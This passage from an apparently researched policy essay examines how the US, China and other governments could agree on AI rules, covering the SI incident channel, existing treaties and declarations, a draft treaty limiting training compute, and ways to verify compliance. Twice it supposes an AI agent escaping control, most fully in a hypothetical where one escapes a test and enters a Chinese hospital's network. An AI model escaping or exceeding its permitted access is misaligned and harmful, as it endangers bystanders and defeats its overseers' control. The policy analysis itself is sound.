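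Amodei agrees that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei thinks the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei also asks Congress for three further measures, including one on chip security. His case for a domestic safety rule therefore relies partly on restrictions aimed at China. It would be weaker if those restrictions failed, or if China pooled its computing power in one project while American companies competed with each other.

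Lifland supports the waiting period but does not think domestic action can make the risk very small. In his view, that would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. The formula behind the table implies that with a six-month lead, the United States could delay for a total of one year without falling behind only if at least half of its rivals' progress came from copying American work. The share would have to be at least three quarters for a two-year delay and nine tenths for a five-year delay.

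## What could governments agree that one country cannot order?

A 60-day wait that binds only American developers shortens their lead over Chinese rivals. If Beijing imposed the same wait on Moonshot and DeepSeek, the lead would stay about the same and both countries would gain time for safety work. Washington cannot order Chinese developers to wait, but it could negotiate an agreement for Beijing to do so.

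Every developer has a home government, even developer D, the imaginary foreign company with no ties to the United States. In an international agreement, those governments consent to a common rule, and each writes it into its own law and enforces it at home. For example, Chinese officials would inspect a Beijing laboratory under Chinese law, and foreign inspectors could join them if China had agreed to that too.

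The United States would need new law as well. A treaty requires the approval of two thirds of the Senate, and many treaties have no effect in American courts until Congress passes a statute to carry them out. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the president alone cannot turn such a treaty into domestic law. Presidents also make agreements without the Senate, but a promise to China's president, Xi Jinping, would not give President Trump any new power over Anthropic. He would still need a statute to order a halt to a training run, just as Truman needed one to seize the steel mills.

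### Treaties, promises, shared tests and warnings

A treaty creates legal obligations between the states that join it. A state that breaks those obligations is answerable to the others, but often no court can make it comply, so in practice the others retaliate or withdraw. A political commitment, such as a summit declaration, creates no legal obligation, and governments can agree on one or abandon it within weeks.

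Governments with different rules can still accept each other's tests, which is called mutual recognition. If Britain had tested whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, Japan could allow the model without repeating the test. This helps only if both governments want the test.

An incident channel is a smaller commitment. It lets officials warn each other, so that Beijing does not mistake an escaped American AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it does not oblige any developer to prevent the escape.

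### What governments have already set up

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, Britain and the United States were among the first to sign. The treaty binds only states that ratify it, and it needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, to take effect. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party must apply it to public authorities, but may choose how to deal with risks from private companies. The treaty also excludes national defence and exempts most research. A state could therefore comply without requiring frontier developers to run any safety tests.

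The United Nations has the widest membership but the least power over developers. In July 2026, all 193 member states met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in consultations before the meeting, governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

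A separate UN scientific panel of 40 experts presented its first report in Geneva. The panel warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. Its chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise the evidence.

Ten governments, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, launched a network of national AI safety institutes in November 2024. Its members have run joint tests to find out why laboratories get different results from the same model. The network cannot make a developer submit a model, and China was not among its founders. Still, governments would need this kind of work to recognize each other's tests, because a government has little reason to trust a foreign test that its own experts cannot reproduce.

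China has started its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai in July 2026. Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to share innovation and build domestic capability. At a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, speakers noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and thought the organisation offered more optics than clear commitments.

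The broadest political text is the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026, which the United States, China, the EU, Britain, Russia and Iran all signed, according to MeriTalk. "Secure and trusted AI" is one of its seven themes, but the declaration is not binding. Governments as far apart as the United States and Iran were unlikely to agree on a text that limited AI training.

The United States has put more effort into Pax Silica, a group it founded in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other things AI depends on. On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the partners as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій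 ШІ від Китаю* (InternetUA, 2026), which relays another report, counts nine governments in all, without Singapore, and says that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week.

The signatories of the San Francisco Declaration agreed to protect sensitive technology from illicit transfer and to set up five working groups, on subjects such as supply chains and the use of AI in important industries. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) points out that the declaration imposes no trade bans or treaty obligations. The declaration also concerns who gets the technology, not how safely developers build it. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the group an "exclusive small circle" that is blockading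 the AI supply chain.

| Arrangement | Members | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Signatories include the EU, Britain and the United States | Binds states that ratify it, once it takes effect |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | None; a forum for discussion |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | None; publishes reports |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Ten founding members, without China | None; technical cooperation |
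| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories, none of them Western | An agreement to found an organisation |
| New Delhi Declaration | Includes the United States, China, the EU and Russia | Political commitment |
| San Francisco Declaration | The United States and nine partners | Political commitment |
| Incident channel | The United States and China | Political commitment |

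None of these puts a duty directly on a developer.

### The US and Chinese incident channel

The US and Chinese governments held their first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of US administration.

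Trump and Xi agreed to restart government talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents. The talks left out chip export controls, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

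The US and China announced the channel on 26 September, after Xi's visit to Washington. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), says they agreed "to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence"). They also set up a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports both points in almost the same words. Neither announcement defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one.

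Suppose an American developer's AI agent escapes a test and enters a Chinese hospital's network. A useful warning would have to arrive within hours and describe the agent's behaviour well enough for the hospital to block it. The US government can give that warning only if the developer has told it about the escape, and no federal law clearly requires such a report. A warning channel between governments would work better if each country also required its own developers to report such escapes.

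A channel between governments also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon.

Trump soon showed little interest in going further. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Days after Xi left, in the same week as his voluntary accord with American companies, Trump turned down calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2 October 2026).

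#### What came of the November meeting

On 10 November, before the two presidents met again at that month's Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Shared methods would be a first step towards mutual recognition.

No agreement on testing was made public. On 19 November, Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on security risks. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) adds that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of their meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

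Bessent reported one result, an agreement between the presidents that a human must be involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it limits how armies use AI and places no requirements on Moonshot or OpenAI. In the same interview, Bessent called the American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

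The new US rule on remote access to chips took effect on the day of the meeting. A former Chinese diplomat explains China's patience in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), saying that China has learned to fulfil its promises step by step instead of all at once. Bargaining this way can keep two governments talking, but it is a poor basis for a limit on AI training, because each would want to see the other stop first.

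### Two proposals for slowing down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

Developing tools to check compliance with a limit on AI would demand less than slowing down. Governments and laboratories would have to pay for research and share some of it, but no developer would have to delay a model before governments agreed on a limit. Negotiators would still have to decide on the limit, who would check it and what would happen to countries that refused it. The tools are still worth having because neither the United States nor China is likely to hold back in return for a promise it cannot check.

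The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, has published a detailed draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of the figure in Biden's Order 14110, and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. People could keep using existing AI applications that were safe.

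The draft would also require owners to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a declared and monitored site. It would ban research that brings superintelligence closer, including work on more efficient training, because better methods would let a developer do more within the same limit.

This is far stricter than anything a government has proposed. Its limit would stop every frontier developer from training a successor to its current model. The draft concedes that the political will does not exist and that advances in AI could make the plan less effective. The second concession has become more important since 2025 because developers have already released models that can attack a network.

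### How could inspectors check?

Counting advanced chips is the natural place to start, because few factories make them. Manufacturers could report every chip they sell, owners could declare where each one is, and inspectors could compare the lists. Older chips would be harder to count, because smugglers have already moved some of them and nobody has a complete list.

We can estimate how many missing chips would matter from the speed of each chip. An H100 performs about 10^15 sixteen-bit operations per second at peak, and perhaps half that during training. A training run of *C* operations on *N* chips therefore takes about *C* / (*N* × 5 × 10^14) seconds.

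| Hidden chips | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 400 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 6 years |
| 10,000 | 2 days | 8 months |

A strict limit is harder to police than a loose one. To enforce a ban on training models with more than 10^24 operations, inspectors would have to find a thousand hidden chips, which might use one or two megawatts and fit in an ordinary warehouse. With a limit of 10^26, they could concentrate on sites with ten thousand chips or more, which need much more power and cooling. But a loose limit allows more dangerous models, and it permits still more capable ones as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for the same result fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^24 in four years.

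At a declared data centre, inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The developer would keep a record of its training run, and inspectors would repeat parts of the run to check whether the recorded training produces the saved weights.

Inspectors would not have to check every chip. Suppose a developer secretly used 1% of its declared chips for a banned run. If inspectors examined snapshots from 300 declared chips picked at random, they would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one from the banned run. The method doesn't cover chips that the developer never declared, so it depends on an accurate count of the developer's chips.

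Governments could agree to test models as well as count chips, because two models trained with the same computing power may differ greatly in what they can do. A national institute could test a model for hacking ability or biological knowledge and share the result with its foreign counterparts. However, the developer could submit one model and use a more capable one internally. To detect this, inspectors would have to match the model they tested to the weights on the developer's servers, which would bring them close to the developer's most valuable secrets.

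### What about countries that refuse?

Under the draft treaty, members would stop supplying AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the coalition. They could then impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or launch military strikes on a facility where people were trying to build superintelligence.

The supply restrictions resemble those that worked for nuclear equipment and ozone-depleting chemicals, but the threat of force is harder to justify. A treaty cannot create a right to attack a state that never signed it. The UN Charter permits force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authority, and it would be hard to show that a training run was an armed attack. A strike on a nuclear-armed country could also start the kind of catastrophe that the treaty was meant to prevent. The proposal accepts this danger on the grounds that superintelligence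 could kill everyone. Someone who considers that unlikely will think the threat of force is more dangerous than the AI development it is meant to stop.

A milder agreement could rely on chips, market access and money instead of force. It would put little pressure on a country that made its own chips, which is one reason China would have to be a founding member rather than a target.

### Objections to an agreement

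Many people doubt that either government would keep its word, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 gives them a precedent. It has no inspections, and the Soviet Union joined it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for years. This is a good argument against an unchecked promise to limit training, but a weaker one against a limit with inspections, because inspectors only have to catch significant cheating before the cheater gains much from it. That looks achievable with present methods for a ban on training runs above 10^26 operations, but not for a ban on research, where the evidence may be a few pages of mathematics and inspectors would have to rely heavily on whistleblowers and spies.

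Inspections raise a sovereignty problem because data centres hold military and commercial secrets, and each government would suspect the other's inspectors of stealing them. The United States and Russia had similar worries about nuclear weapons, yet their New START treaty allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, so such access can end when relations worsen. For AI, engineers could reduce the exposure of secrets by building equipment that reports only whether a run stayed within the limit, though both sides would have to trust that equipment.

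Poorer countries may object that the agreement would protect the countries already ahead in AI. The UN panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, which leaves roughly 10% for all other countries. India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for a similar reason, since the treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons and forbade others to acquire them.

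A cap on training would hold back the leaders first and let others catch up, while an expensive licence would favour companies that already had the staff and money to get one. The leaders could also offer access to their models in return for accepting the rule, much as the Montreal Protocol paid poorer members' costs. After June 2026, such an offer would need guarantees. Tanner and colleagues found that many members of Pax Silica already wanted reassurance about access because of the hold on Fable 5.

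The most immediate obstacle is the US government's position. In June 2026 it persuaded 34 other countries to sign a declaration that favours pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Trump repeated that preference in Shenzhen. But the same administration has signed the New Delhi Declaration and agreed to the channel with China, so supporters of an agreement can argue that it objects mainly to global rules, not to all cooperation. Narrow bilateral steps, such as common definitions of an incident, may therefore be possible. This record does not suggest that Trump would accept a limit on American training runs, and a later president who did would still need Congress.

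### A deal between Washington and Beijing alone

An agreement between the US and China would cover the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and the Chinese companies Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Each government could also apply the agreement to its own companies' training runs abroad.

An agreement between governments would directly address the fear that whoever slows down will lose. It could also apply before a Chinese developer published its weights, which American rules on hosting and downloads cannot do.

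But it would not bind Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada or Sakana in Japan. None of them is at the frontier today, and a short-term agreement might not need them. Over several years, cheaper training would let more developers reach abilities that only the leaders have now, and some companies might move to a country outside the deal. The agreement also would not affect copies of Kimi K3 and other models that people have already downloaded.

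To put pressure on anyone who stayed out, the two countries would also need help from the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan, the other main suppliers of chips and chipmaking equipment. Taiwan would be the most awkward partner, because Beijing claims it as Chinese territory and would not sign a treaty beside it. But Taiwan may be able to cooperate without joining the treaty. It endorsed the principles of Pax Silica in a separate joint statement, and its officials could apply a common rule on chip exports.
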